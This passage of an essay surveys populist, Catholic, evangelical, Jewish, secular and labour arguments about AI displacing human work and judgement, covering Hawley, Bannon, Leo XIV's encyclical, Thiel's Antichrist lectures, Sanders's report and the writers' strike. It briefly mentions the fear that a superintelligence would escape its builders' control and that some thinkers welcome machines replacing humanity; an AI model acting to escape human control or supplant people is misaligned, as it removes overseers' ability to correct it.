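2. A few companies are building AI that could do most human work and make many decisions that people now make. (Empirical)
3. People who lose their work and their say in decisions also lose the independence that self-government requires. (Empirical)
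4. The leaders of these companies look down on ordinary human life and want to transcend or replace it. (About motives)
5. The change would be very hard to reverse, and the public has never agreed to it. (Empirical)
6. Nobody should impose an irreversible change on a people without its consent. (Moral)

They conclude that government, acting for the people, should restrain the companies.

The claim about motives has the least support, and the conclusion follows about as well without it. The claim makes the argument populist, but also easier to attack, because a sincere founder who likes ordinary people looks like a counterexample.

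Amodei is an unexpected supporter of the claim about independence. Blaze Media quotes him as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Pensioners seem to count against this view, because they have a great deal of political influence without working. But they live among people who do work, and no modern country has been a democracy in which hardly anybody works, so there is little evidence for or against the view.

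The principle about consent is too broad. The printing press and the car both changed society irreversibly without a vote. Populists would have to limit the principle to changes of exceptional size or danger and then show that AI is one of them, so their argument would still depend on the empirical claims.

### What they ask for

In September 2025, Hawley argued that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents and advise on critical medical treatment. He wants companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and he wants the government to inspect frontier systems. He would give Americans property rights in their data and repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. He also wants standards to protect children who use chatbots, and he opposes any federal ban on state AI laws. These rules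 would directly preserve many jobs, but if self-driving trucks turned out to crash less often than human drivers, reserving the work for people would lead to more deaths.

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for a narrower measure, "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, those who signed included Bannon, Miller, Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative, the conservative activist Ryan Girdusky and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that around three dozen church leaders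 also signed. The signatories asked for an executive order, compared the proposed controls with those on nuclear material and aircraft, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Axios found that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

Humans First's slogan is that technology should serve humans, "not replace them", but the letter offers workers little protection from being replaced. The signatories mention workers, though their main examples are AI systems that help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. An inspector could find those abilities in a test, but would presumably approve a safe, obedient model that did the work of an entire accounts department.

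### Disagreements on the right

Miller signed the letter, but at NatCon he went much further, calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and a campaign to stigmatize anyone who tries to build it. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who gave the conference's opening speech, agrees with him about transhumanism but not about AI in general. She called transhumanism incompatible with conservatism by definition. But she told the audience that conservatives shouldn't "cower in a Luddite crouch", and she supports AI in health care and transport. She accepts AI that assists people, but not AI that substitutes for human knowledge, relationships or craft. A self-driving truck could count as either, whereas Hawley would forbid it.

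Littlejohn makes a similar distinction in WORLD, arguing that one can condemn an ideology, as Hawley did, or a company's business model without condemning the technology. He thinks politicians can still steer the technology. Toscano wants labour unions to help steer it, because they have long experience of technological change. Nguyen described this idea as one that was once heretical at such a conference. Toscano borrows from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who saw modern history as a "double movement" in which markets expand and society mobilizes to protect itself. Toscano wants the Trump administration to bring both sides into government to negotiate.

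Stokes, who interviewed Bannon and Bovard, is a Christian who doesn't believe in superintelligence, and he compares talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire. He also rejects Bannon's claim that data centres are draining aquifers, because he estimates that they use about 0.2 percent of the fresh water Americans consume. That national figure doesn't rule out shortages in a particular dry county. He doubts the laboratories' forecasts about jobs, although his own start-up no longer hires junior programmers because AI does their work.

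He disagrees with the populists most seriously about regulation. In Blaze Media he accuses the big laboratories of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments will trust only them to build it. If he is right, government approval could protect Google and OpenAI from smaller competitors and concentrate the power that Bannon wants to break up. The signatories of the May letter could reduce this risk by exempting small models, but the richest companies would still find it easiest to afford expensive tests.

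### China

The standard reply to all such proposals is that restraint would give China the lead. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) also reports that Bannon answered this argument that week at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event organized by the Future of Life Institute. He told the audience "We're not doomers" and proposed curbs on the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China. He would also remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

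Bannon presumably reasons that America can safely slow down if China can't catch up. Controls on chips could delay China, but nobody can be sure for how long, because China trains its own researchers and makes some of its own chips. Expelling Chinese scientists might well backfire, since they do a good deal of the research in American laboratories and many would take their experience home. It would also punish people for their nationality, whatever they had done.

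An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) instead accuses the "globalists" who raise the objection of being insincere and wanting to protect their sales. Some companies may well be inconsistent in this way, but their warnings about China could be correct even if their motives are selfish.

Miller rejects the idea of a race because he thinks whichever country built a superintelligence would lose control of it, so America and China would each gain by stopping. He adds that neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban once both understood this. That is correct if both governments are convinced, but either might think the danger exaggerated, or trust its own engineers to keep control, and then be tempted to continue in secret. Johnson and Miller therefore disagree mainly about whether the winner could control what it had built, and Johnson's warning is strongest if the winner could.

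Toscano told NatCon that "beat China" had become a demand to give up everything else, including a happier future for one's children. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* calls beating China the "master rationale" of the White House and its allies. This rationale is a much stronger argument against some proposals than others. A unilateral ban on frontier training could plausibly let China overtake the United States. A few weeks of safety tests would carry much less of that risk, and a rule that only humans may drive trucks in Missouri would have little direct effect on who builds the best model.

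### Founders and "transhumanists"

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, defended the industry at NatCon by comparing technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him from the audience that AI developers "explicitly want mass unemployment" and see humanity as a bootloader for superintelligence. Nguyen reported that Sankar answered, "The AI genie is out of the bottle — that doesn't imply a transhumanist future." Sankar described AI as a tool for enterprising Americans, but granted that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI.

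Sankar made the better argument in this exchange. Few developers have said anything like what Miller attributed to them, and people can build AI without wanting to leave humanity behind. But good character doesn't answer Bannon's question about who decides. The Founding Fathers submitted their constitution to elected conventions in the states, which is roughly the kind of consent Bannon thinks technology companies have skipped. Bovard has a more personal version of this worry. She told Blaze Media that she doesn't want Thiel, who co-founded Sankar's company, leading her coalition, because he doesn't share her values.

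The word "transhumanist" is also confusing. In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, Allen defines transhumanism as a quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". That is much broader than merging with machines, and might include a heart pacemaker. In Blaze Media's *There's an insidious movement sweeping across the globe*, he calls it "essentially a religious worldview", which is narrower. Some people accept the label, such as the philosopher Max More, whom Humanity+'s *Philosophy* lists as a participant in a debate with Allen. But Stokes says that he and many others who work in AI have no love for transhumanism.

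Hawley's label "transhumanist" covers people with very different aims. An investor in longevity research wants humans to live longer, while Sutton is content for digital minds to take over. A company that automates its call centre may have no opinion about the human future. Hawley can call all three transhumanist only if he judges them by the results he expects, and he would have to show for each one that those results will follow.

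### Echoes of the "great replacement"

"Replacement" already had another meaning on the far right. The Conversation's *What is the great replacement theory?* describes a conspiracy theory, with origins in the late nineteenth century, that Jews and some Western elites are plotting to replace white people with people of non-European descent. Purdue University Libraries' *Great Replacement* identifies talk of a migrant "invasion" as one of the theory's prominent forms.

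Miller and Allen both describe AI in the language of immigration. At NatCon, Miller praised stronger borders against "alien people" and asked why the administration was neglecting its "digital borders" against "alien intelligences". He told anyone worried about immigrants "out-breeding our native populations" to wait until they saw how fast superintelligences could copy themselves. Allen calls Musk's robots "algorithmic immigrants". In September 2026 he debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before what *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) called a "hard-right crowd". He described a data centre as an incubator for such immigrants, which he said had already "invaded other companies".

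Both stories use the word "replace", and both have an elite letting in outsiders who multiply, refuse to assimilate and take what belongs to the natives. But the conspiracy theory is about race, and it depends on a secret plot with Jews at its centre. Miller and Allen are talking about machines displacing human beings of every race, and they rely largely on what developers say in public. Miller even complains that superintelligences "won't be Christian or Jewish". Their language is evidence that they are appealing to an audience already hostile to immigration, and that Miller shares that hostility, but not that they believe the conspiracy theory. Hawley doesn't make the comparison in his speech, and he defines the people he fears elites will replace by their work.

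Critics noticed the parallel before these speeches. The Battleground's *The Inhuman Condition* (2023), a left-wing essay on machines taking over care and creative work, suggests that the theory might be "right for the wrong reasons". *The Great Replacement Fallacy*, which The Battleground published later that year, compares the panic about migrants with forecasts of how many jobs AI would take. Both essays treat replacement by machines as a more real threat than replacement by migrants, so they give little support to the idea that worrying about machines is racist.

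The metaphor is still poor, even for the populists' own purposes. An immigrant is a person, with the same worth that Hawley claims for the common man, and usually chooses to come. Companies buy robots and decide whether to replace workers with them.

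## What do religious critics argue?

Christian critics of AI share the populists' starting claim that ordinary people have a worth that doesn't depend on intelligence or output. They base it on the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his own image. Jews and Christians have generally concluded from this that every person has a dignity no machine can have. The Catholic Church has been applying this idea to industry since the nineteenth century.

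### Catholic teaching on work

Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on labour, on 15 May 1891. An encyclical is a letter from a pope to the whole church and one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Leo described workers as "isolated and helpless" against hard-hearted employers and unchecked competition. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but also argued that employers owe their workers a living wage and that workers may form associations to protect themselves.

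These remedies depend on employers needing workers. A mill owner in 1891 could pay badly, but a strike could still hurt him because he couldn't run the mill without workers. An owner whose machines need no staff can ignore a strike. If AI ever does most work, the church will need an argument that doesn't rely on workers' bargaining power.

In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguishes the objective side of work, meaning the product and the tools, from the subjective side, meaning the person who does it. He says work is "for man", and not man "for work". If a furniture company replaces a carpenter with a machine that makes better chairs, the customers lose nothing, but the carpenter loses the chance to use her judgement, to get better at something difficult and to support her family by doing it. Better chairs don't make up for that loss. John Paul regards technology as the worker's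 ally, but says it can become almost an enemy when it supplants her.

A generous payment from the state wouldn't fully answer this argument, since the carpenter has lost more than money. But much paid work is dull, and people often develop more by raising children or playing in a band. John Paul would count much of that as work too, because he uses the word for nearly any purposeful human activity. He might therefore accept a society in which machines did all the paid jobs, if everyone had an income and something worthwhile to do. His argument is a clearer objection to idleness and dependence than to automation. Francis addressed automation more bluntly in *Laudato Si'* (2015), where he wrote that technological progress should not aim to increasingly replace human work.

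In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It says that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and that people who equate the two will start to value one another by the tasks they can perform. Its practical complaints include that AI can strip workers of skills, subject them to constant surveillance and make them keep pace with machines. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the later encyclical, notes that *Antiqua et Nova* also warned against lethal autonomous weapons and applied the principle of subsidiarity to AI. Under this principle, decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, so a town or a profession should have some say as well as a national government.

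### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV took his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and he signed his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on that letter's 135th anniversary. The Vatican released it ten days later. The Vatican's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". *A comprehensive reading* points out that the encyclical has much more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*, because a pope is now teaching in his own name what two Vatican departments had analysed.

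Leo begins his main argument with the "technocratic paradigm" (paragraphs 92–96), Francis's term for the habit of treating everything, including people, as material to measure, control and make more efficient. A hospital manager with this habit might buy scheduling software to shorten the average wait, and then count a nurse's ten minutes with a frightened patient as waste. The manager hasn't decided that the patient doesn't matter, but can no longer see why those ten minutes do. This criticism would apply to a well-behaved AI system as much as to a dangerous one.

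Paragraph 99 concerns why AI is not a person, and *Antiqua et Nova* explains the Catholic reasoning at more length. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a creature with a body, who learns from experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation and is open to truth and goodness for their own sake. A program that produces the same sentences has had none of those experiences. This argument is persuasive for a system trained on text, but less so for a robot that learns from years of contact with people. That difference wouldn't ultimately matter to Catholics, who hold that God creates each human soul directly.

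In paragraph 107, Leo argues that it isn't enough for a few people to align AI, since everyone else would have to live with values they had no say in. An engineer could fairly reply that someone has to learn how to give a system *any* values reliably before it makes sense to argue about whose. Leo's point still holds, because solving the engineering problem would make the choice of values more important.

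He then calls for "disarming" AI (110). Leo had used similar language since the evening of his election, when he wished the world a peace that was "unarmed and disarming". Disarming a person means taking away the weapon without harming the person, and Leo seems to intend something similar for AI, since he considers it a valuable tool. He goes on to describe invention as a share in God's creation (111), which rules out simple hostility to technology but also makes engineers answerable for what they choose to invent.

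The passage on transhumanism and human limits (115–122) is the closest to what Hawley and Allen say. Transhumanists hope to use technology to eliminate ageing, dependence and perhaps death. In Christian teaching, however, a creature is limited by definition, and people learn to love one another partly because they need one another. But medicine also pushes back limits, and Catholics run a great many hospitals. The Vatican usually responds by allowing treatment that restores health and being suspicious of enhancement beyond it. That distinction works for a hip replacement but less well for a vaccine, which gives healthy people an immunity they never had.

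Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (126). "Surpassed" is less clear than "replaced", because machines already surpass people at arithmetic and chess. He presumably means that nobody should treat humanity as a stage on the way to something better, as Moravec and Sutton do. It is harder to say whether he also rules out superintelligence. A machine that outperformed everyone at every cognitive task would surpass human abilities, but a Catholic who thinks that worth has nothing to do with ability could deny that it had surpassed humanity. Leo therefore condemns successionism more clearly than he condemns any particular machine.

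The fourth chapter discusses work after truth and education, so work seems to be one more activity through which people form their judgement. People who hand their decisions to software may keep their jobs or their places at school, but they lose practice at deciding things for themselves, a loss that job counts alone don't measure.

### Where the Vatican differs from the populists

Pope Leo and Hawley could agree on much about dignity and work, and Bannon is Catholic. But Leo's view of human dignity includes migrants. In *Dilexi Te*, an exhortation on the poor from October 2025, he wrote that where others build walls, the church builds bridges. The following month he called the treatment of migrants in the United States "extremely disrespectful". Miller and Allen try to make AI frightening by comparing it to immigration. Someone who believes that migrants bear God's image and machines don't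 has a reason to reject that comparison altogether.

The Vatican also looks to international institutions, which many on the populist right distrust. In his message for the January 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis asked for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. Leo's "disarming" would make little sense if only one side did it, so China would have to take part, whereas Bannon wants to cut China off.

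The pope is not a progressive ally in every respect. Subsidiarity gives him a reason to want local authorities involved, and Hawley defends state AI laws on similar grounds. The church also bases its resistance to redesigning human beings on the same doctrine of the person as its opposition to abortion. Catholic teaching on AI probably predates the present coalition and fits no party in it very well.

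### Evangelical statements

American evangelicals have no central authority, so their position has to be pieced together from statements that leaders sign and resolutions that denominations pass. In April 2019, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released the first important statement, the Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI. About 65 leaders endorsed it at first. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) describes its twelve articles, each of which states something the signatories affirm and something they deny.

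The signatories accept that AI can "inform and aid" moral decisions, but hold that humans "alone bear the responsibility for moral decision making" and may not hand it over. They deny that technology is morally neutral, and object to AI made for sexual pleasure and to coercive uses of personal data. Their position on work is close to John Paul II's. They say that human worth doesn't reduce to economic contribution, and that people shouldn't use AI as an excuse for lives of pure leisure, even if society grows rich enough to afford them.

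Some sympathetic readers found the statement thin. David Brenner, a lawyer who helped found the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon and had reviewed a draft, thought it "anemic" about how sin affects the people developing AI and wanted a more positive account of what AI could do. These criticisms seem fair, since the signatories say who is responsible for a machine's actions but give little help to a pastor advising a parishioner who designs one.

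In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reported that it was believed to be the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. Such resolutions express the meeting's opinion and don't bind local churches. The resolution accepts that these technologies will "surpass human ability in particular ways". It says that people have value because they bear God's image, and that this value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". It also accuses society of defining humanity by its capacities rather than by a status that God grants. The delegates made a general request to leaders in government and industry for "the utmost care and discernment".

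In a later resolution, delegates at the June meeting in Orlando said digital worship should not replace in-person services for those able to attend, and affirmed baptism and Communion in person over "virtual or digitally mediated substitutes" (Religion News Service, 2026). The resolution applies even to a livestream that uses no AI. The delegates' reason was that some things require people to be physically together, which is also the main religious objection to companion apps.

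The letter to Trump of 21 May 2025 is the most political of these documents. Its lead signatories were Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a network of Hispanic evangelical churches. The head of the Assemblies of God also signed. The signatories tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and urge him to convene an advisory council that would include people of faith. Moore's request for tools that cure diseases comes from this letter, in which the signatories also reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Future of Life Institute hosts the text on its campaign website, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), and its representatives gave the letter to journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

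The signatories insist that America must win the AI race, saying "There is no alternative." But Perrigo notes that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI. If the signatories mean that race, they want America to win it without building AGI, which is inconsistent. They could consistently mean a race to build the best tools, but they would then have to explain how America should respond if China built smarter-than-human machines. As worded, their objection to such machines would also no longer apply if researchers learned how to control them.

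They add that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary, but this is doubtful. In Genesis, Adam tends the garden before the Fall, so work is part of the good life, and painful toil comes later as a punishment. The Qur'an promises that no toil or weariness will touch people in paradise. Many traditions include warnings against idleness, but they also include a hope for rest.

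### Image of God, dominion, idolatry and Babel

These documents draw on four biblical ideas, which forbid different things.

The belief that people are made in the image of God mainly rules out ranking them by what they can do. If intelligence gave people their worth, a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia would be worth less than the rest of us, and a superintelligence would be worth more than anybody. The belief also rules out treating a machine as a person, but it doesn't by itself rule out replacing a worker. *Image and Artifact*, a confessional statement in 24 articles, denies that it is just to displace people "as though their worth were measured by what a machine can do more cheaply". An employer who automated a dangerous job and gave the workers good pensions might be displacing them without measuring their worth that way.

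**Dominion** comes from the same chapter of Genesis, where God tells the first humans to fill the earth and govern it. Evangelicals read this as permission to make tools and a duty to remain in charge of them. The 2019 signatories deny that any technology should "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone. This idea does the most to rule out autonomous superintelligence, but it also applies to a benefits official who approves whatever an AI system recommends. Some religious leaders apply much the same reasoning to weapons. In April 2026, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a cross-faith letter (ARI, 2026) whose signatories argue that machines cannot grasp "the moral and spiritual gravity of ending a human life". They also point out that no American law restricts the use of autonomous weapons without human oversight.

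**Idolatry** is the worship of something people have made. Miller relied on this idea when he called superintelligence a "false god". Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths and can't speak, and *Antiqua et Nova*, in a passage Perrigo quotes, says AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can speak, or seems to. Idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, so a church could accept the psalm and still let a laboratory build whatever it liked, as long as nobody trusted the result as they should trust God. The psalm would be an argument against building the machine only if its makers intended people to worship it, or could foresee that they would.

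In the story of **Babel**, people who share one language build a city and a tower reaching to the heavens to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. *Image and Artifact* applies the story to uploading minds and merging with machines, which it calls "a tower of Babel raised in silicon". On this reading, the story forbids people from trying to escape their condition as created beings. Other readers think the story is about empire, and that the sin is gathering everyone into one project under a single will. That reading counts against a company whose model everyone depends on, but it might count equally against a world authority set up to restrain the company.

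The Bible doesn't settle which reading to prefer, and Christians who work in AI can find support in it as well.

### Demons and the end of the world

Some Christians go further and suspect that AI is demonic. The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, has suggested that people may be giving a nonhuman spirit a body by building AI. Others conclude that chatbots fulfil a prophecy in the Book of Revelation, in which a beast's followers make an image of it that receives breath and speaks.

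None of the church documents described here depends on anything like this. The Southern Baptists wrote that they wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". (Eschatological hope is the Christian expectation that God will complete his purposes at the end of history.) It is also almost impossible to test a claim that a spirit inhabits a data centre, whereas anyone can check whether a firm has handed decisions to software.

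Belief in providence can make people less worried about AI. The 2019 signatories say that nothing humans create will be able to "supplant humanity as His image-bearers", and the 2023 resolution says that God will end the world in his own time. Someone who believes both might conclude that AI can't cause human extinction, and therefore reject the most dramatic reason for a prohibition. These evangelicals' view that humanity can't be replaced in the deepest sense is compatible with Leo's view that it must not be, just as Christians forbid murder while believing that a murderer can't destroy his victim's soul. And even if God has promised that humanity will survive, a catastrophe could still kill most people, so believers still have reason to be careful.

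### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a Christian, has answered the critics in religious terms. He made news in June 2025 by hesitating when asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. That autumn he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules just before the end of history. Thiel expects him to be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

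Thiel argues that modern technology lets humanity destroy itself, with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. He expects frightened people to accept almost any government that promises to prevent this. In his view, only a world government could reliably stop dangerous research everywhere, and it would be an inescapable tyranny. Saint Paul wrote that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel thinks this is how the Antichrist will advertise himself. He told Douthat that the way to take over the world would be to talk constantly about Armageddon. By this reasoning, people who campaign to halt AI would be preparing the way for the Antichrist, whatever they intend, and in the lectures Thiel mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

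The warning about the Antichrist includes a serious argument that doesn't depend on religious belief. A permanent worldwide ban on some kind of computing would need inspectors, and if the necessary hardware became cheap enough, they might need to look almost everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point without theology in 2019, when he considered whether only very intrusive surveillance could protect a civilization that kept inventing easy ways to destroy itself. Opponents of superintelligence should say how much enforcement they would accept.

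But Thiel moves from "some restraint" to "world government" much too quickly. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty banning chemical weapons, and inspectors visit factories under it without any need for a world government. Training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a small chemistry lab. Thiel also considers only one route to global tyranny. Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might instead make good use of the surveillance and military technology in which Thiel invests. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was helping the Antichrist. That may be true, but a ruler who controlled a superintelligence would surely be at least as hard to escape as one empowered by a treaty.

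The argument is also too broad as theology. If fear of catastrophe is the Antichrist's instrument, then every campaign against nuclear testing was too. Francis's proposed treaty on AI would also be suspect, although a Catholic could answer that nations cooperating under a treaty remain separate nations.

### Could God give a machine a soul?

In 1950, Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the religious objection that machines cannot think because thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines. Turing was not much impressed by theology, but he answered in its own terms. He argued that if God is all-powerful, he can give a soul to whatever he likes. People who built such machines would be usurping God's power no more than parents do by having children, and would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

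*Image and Artifact* draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It argues that if even a child's soul is a direct gift from God, engineers certainly can't produce one from circuits. The inference is sound against engineers who claim to manufacture souls, but it does little against Turing, who says only that God might give a machine one. A believer can reply that God hasn't promised to do so, which is a reason to doubt that a machine has a soul but not a proof that it can't.

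Jewish tradition has an older discussion of an artificial man. The Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and commentary, tells how the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him. When the man didn't answer, Rabbi Zeira recognized what he was and told him to return to his dust. Later writers called such a creature a golem. *Image and Artifact* notes that the famous version about Rabbi Loew of Prague is largely a nineteenth-century literary creation. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered in a legal opinion whether a golem could count toward the ten men that Jewish law requires for public prayer. He decided that it could not, reasoning that Rabbi Zeira wouldn't have destroyed the creature if it could have been counted. He also reasoned that destroying it wasn't murder, because no woman had carried it in her womb.

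The story doesn't condemn Rava for making the man. It follows his remark that the righteous could create a world if they wished, whereas the Southern Baptists have stated that God alone has the power to create life. Rabbi Zeira identified the golem because it couldn't speak, while Rabbi Ashkenazi relied on where it came from. Both tests exclude a silent man of clay, but a chatbot passes the speech test, so religious thinkers who want to exclude machines now have to rely on origin.

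### What a non-believer can accept

People who don't believe in God can't appeal to the image of God, but they can accept much of what the doctrine protects. In most secular accounts of human rights, people are also equal in worth whatever their talents, but the reason is harder to explain. If people have this worth because they can reason, an AI system that reasons better seems to have a stronger claim to it. If they have it because they can suffer and have lives that go well or badly, a person with dementia still has it and a superintelligence that feels nothing does not. But a conscious machine would then have a claim of its own, a possibility that the religious doctrine rules out in advance and a non-believer has to leave open. When the National Association of Evangelicals opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, it could simply assert that people, not machines, are made in God's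 image. A secular group would have needed an argument about consciousness or, better, could have made no claim about machines' status.

The idea behind dominion, that humans should remain responsible, loses very little without the command in Genesis. A program can't be fined or imprisoned, and a victim of an automated decision needs a person who can explain it and put it right. These are good reasons to keep someone responsible, but they don't show that humans must make every decision. If a machine diagnosed a disease much more accurately than any doctor, a secular patient might sensibly want the machine's diagnosis and a doctor who is accountable for using it.

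In secular terms, the warning against idolatry becomes a warning about misplaced trust. Psychologists have found that people supervising automated systems often accept wrong advice they could have caught, a tendency called automation bias. Unlike the biblical warning, the secular one weakens as machines improve, since trusting a reliable system isn't a mistake. Babel's argument for respecting human limits is harder to restate without religion. If no creator set those limits, they have no authority of their own and each needs a separate defence. It isn't obvious that anyone should defend dying of old age at 80. The reading of Babel as a story about concentrated power doesn't depend on religious belief, and neither does Leo's complaint that a few people would choose the values for everyone else.

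A non-believer can agree with John Paul II that a carpenter who loses her job loses more than her wages, and can check this by asking people who have lost theirs. But a non-believer can't say that God called her to make chairs. If she turned out to be happier without the job, the secular version of the argument would give no reason to object to her losing it.

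## Is AI replacing workers, and what do labour and the left conclude?

The popes wrote mostly about what work does for a person. American unions and socialists share that concern, but they write more about who owns the machines and who keeps the money they save. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made this case more loudly than any other American politician, and his staff set it out at length in October 2025.

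### Sanders on "artificial labor"

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, opens by reporting that since 1973, American productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because weekly wages leave out health insurance and other benefits, which have become a larger part of pay. But most economists accept that typical pay has grown more slowly than productivity, so it's reasonable to ask who will get the gains from AI.

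Sanders's staff call AI and automation "artificial labor" when they are used as a workforce. Their best evidence that companies want it to pay people less is what companies tell investors and customers. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, listed the rise in drivers' wages since 2014 under "the problem". Its competitor Aurora promised to cut driver costs by roughly 24 to 40 percent and listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages. The staff explain the companies' motives by the ordinary wish to save money, without bringing in transhumanism as Hawley does, which makes their account much easier to believe.

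The staff's headline estimate, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, is far weaker. It includes the jobs of 89% of fast food workers and 47% of truck drivers. The staff used ChatGPT to predict, from federal descriptions of jobs across the economy, which tasks machines could do. But ChatGPT has no special information about what a restaurant chain will buy in 2033, and an employer may keep a person on even when a machine could do the job. The staff concede that the estimate has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and call it one potential future. Sanders was less careful, saying he was afraid it "may be an underestimate", according to Common Dreams.

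The staff recommend a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a "robot tax" on large corporations. They would also require those corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let workers elect at least 45% of the board. They want to more than double union membership, and they criticize Trump for firing a member of the federal labour board and ending collective bargaining for a million government workers. Companies could still automate under these proposals, but workers would get more of the proceeds and some say in the decision.

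By September 2026 Sanders had gone further and was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. NPR reported that he complained at the Pro-Human Assembly that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". He now sounds much like Bannon on public consent, though Sanders blames the profit motive, while Bannon doubts the developers' loyalty to the country.

### Bargaining over machines

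The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has a more modest programme. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight priorities, beginning with collective bargaining. The federation wants employers to negotiate before they adopt new technology, warn workers before cutting jobs, and offer retraining and income support to those who lose them. It also wants a human to review automated decisions about hiring, pay and discipline, and workers to be able to override AI without retaliation. A nurse who thought the software had misread a patient's condition could then overrule the software without risking her job. So the federation is defending workers' authority as well as their jobs. It doesn't ask for any limit on how capable AI may become.

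Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so most have nobody to bargain for them. The AFL-CIO therefore wants legislation as well as collective bargaining. In a letter to Congress on the Economic Policy Institute's website, it and other organizations warned that a narrow or rigid federal law would soon be obsolete and leave workers exposed to new tools.

A strong union can achieve a lot through bargaining. In May 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After 148 days the two sides agreed on a contract under which AI can't count as a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material. These rules protect pay because writers earn less for revising a script than for writing one. Without them, a studio could have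 generated a bad first draft with AI and paid a writer the lower rate to fix it.

Under the contract, a studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it. The two sides didn't settle whether studios may train AI on old scripts, and the union reserved the right to object. The contract also sets a minimum number of writers for many series, though a studio can still save money by making fewer series. The writers won these terms because the studios needed them, just as a mill owner in 1891 needed his workers.

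The writers' terms are close to what the original Luddites wanted. The Nottinghamshire knitters who began smashing stocking frames in 1811 did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was more than two centuries old and which they used every day. They broke the frames of employers who made shoddy goods, hired people without an apprenticeship or paid less than the customary rate, and they often left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Some cloth finishers in Yorkshire did want to be rid of the new machines altogether, but the knitters were fighting over who controlled the machines and on what terms. Thiel uses the word differently when he describes the Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science.

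### When automation costs jobs

A machine substitutes for workers when it does what they used to do, and complements them when it makes the rest of their work more valuable. The same machine often does both. Suppose a firm employs ten people to prepare tax returns, each working 40 hours a week at $30 an hour. A return takes ten hours, six for entering data and four for advising the client, so the firm completes 40 returns a week at a labour cost of $300 each. Then it buys software that enters the data for $20 a return. A return now takes four hours of human time and costs $140, including the software.

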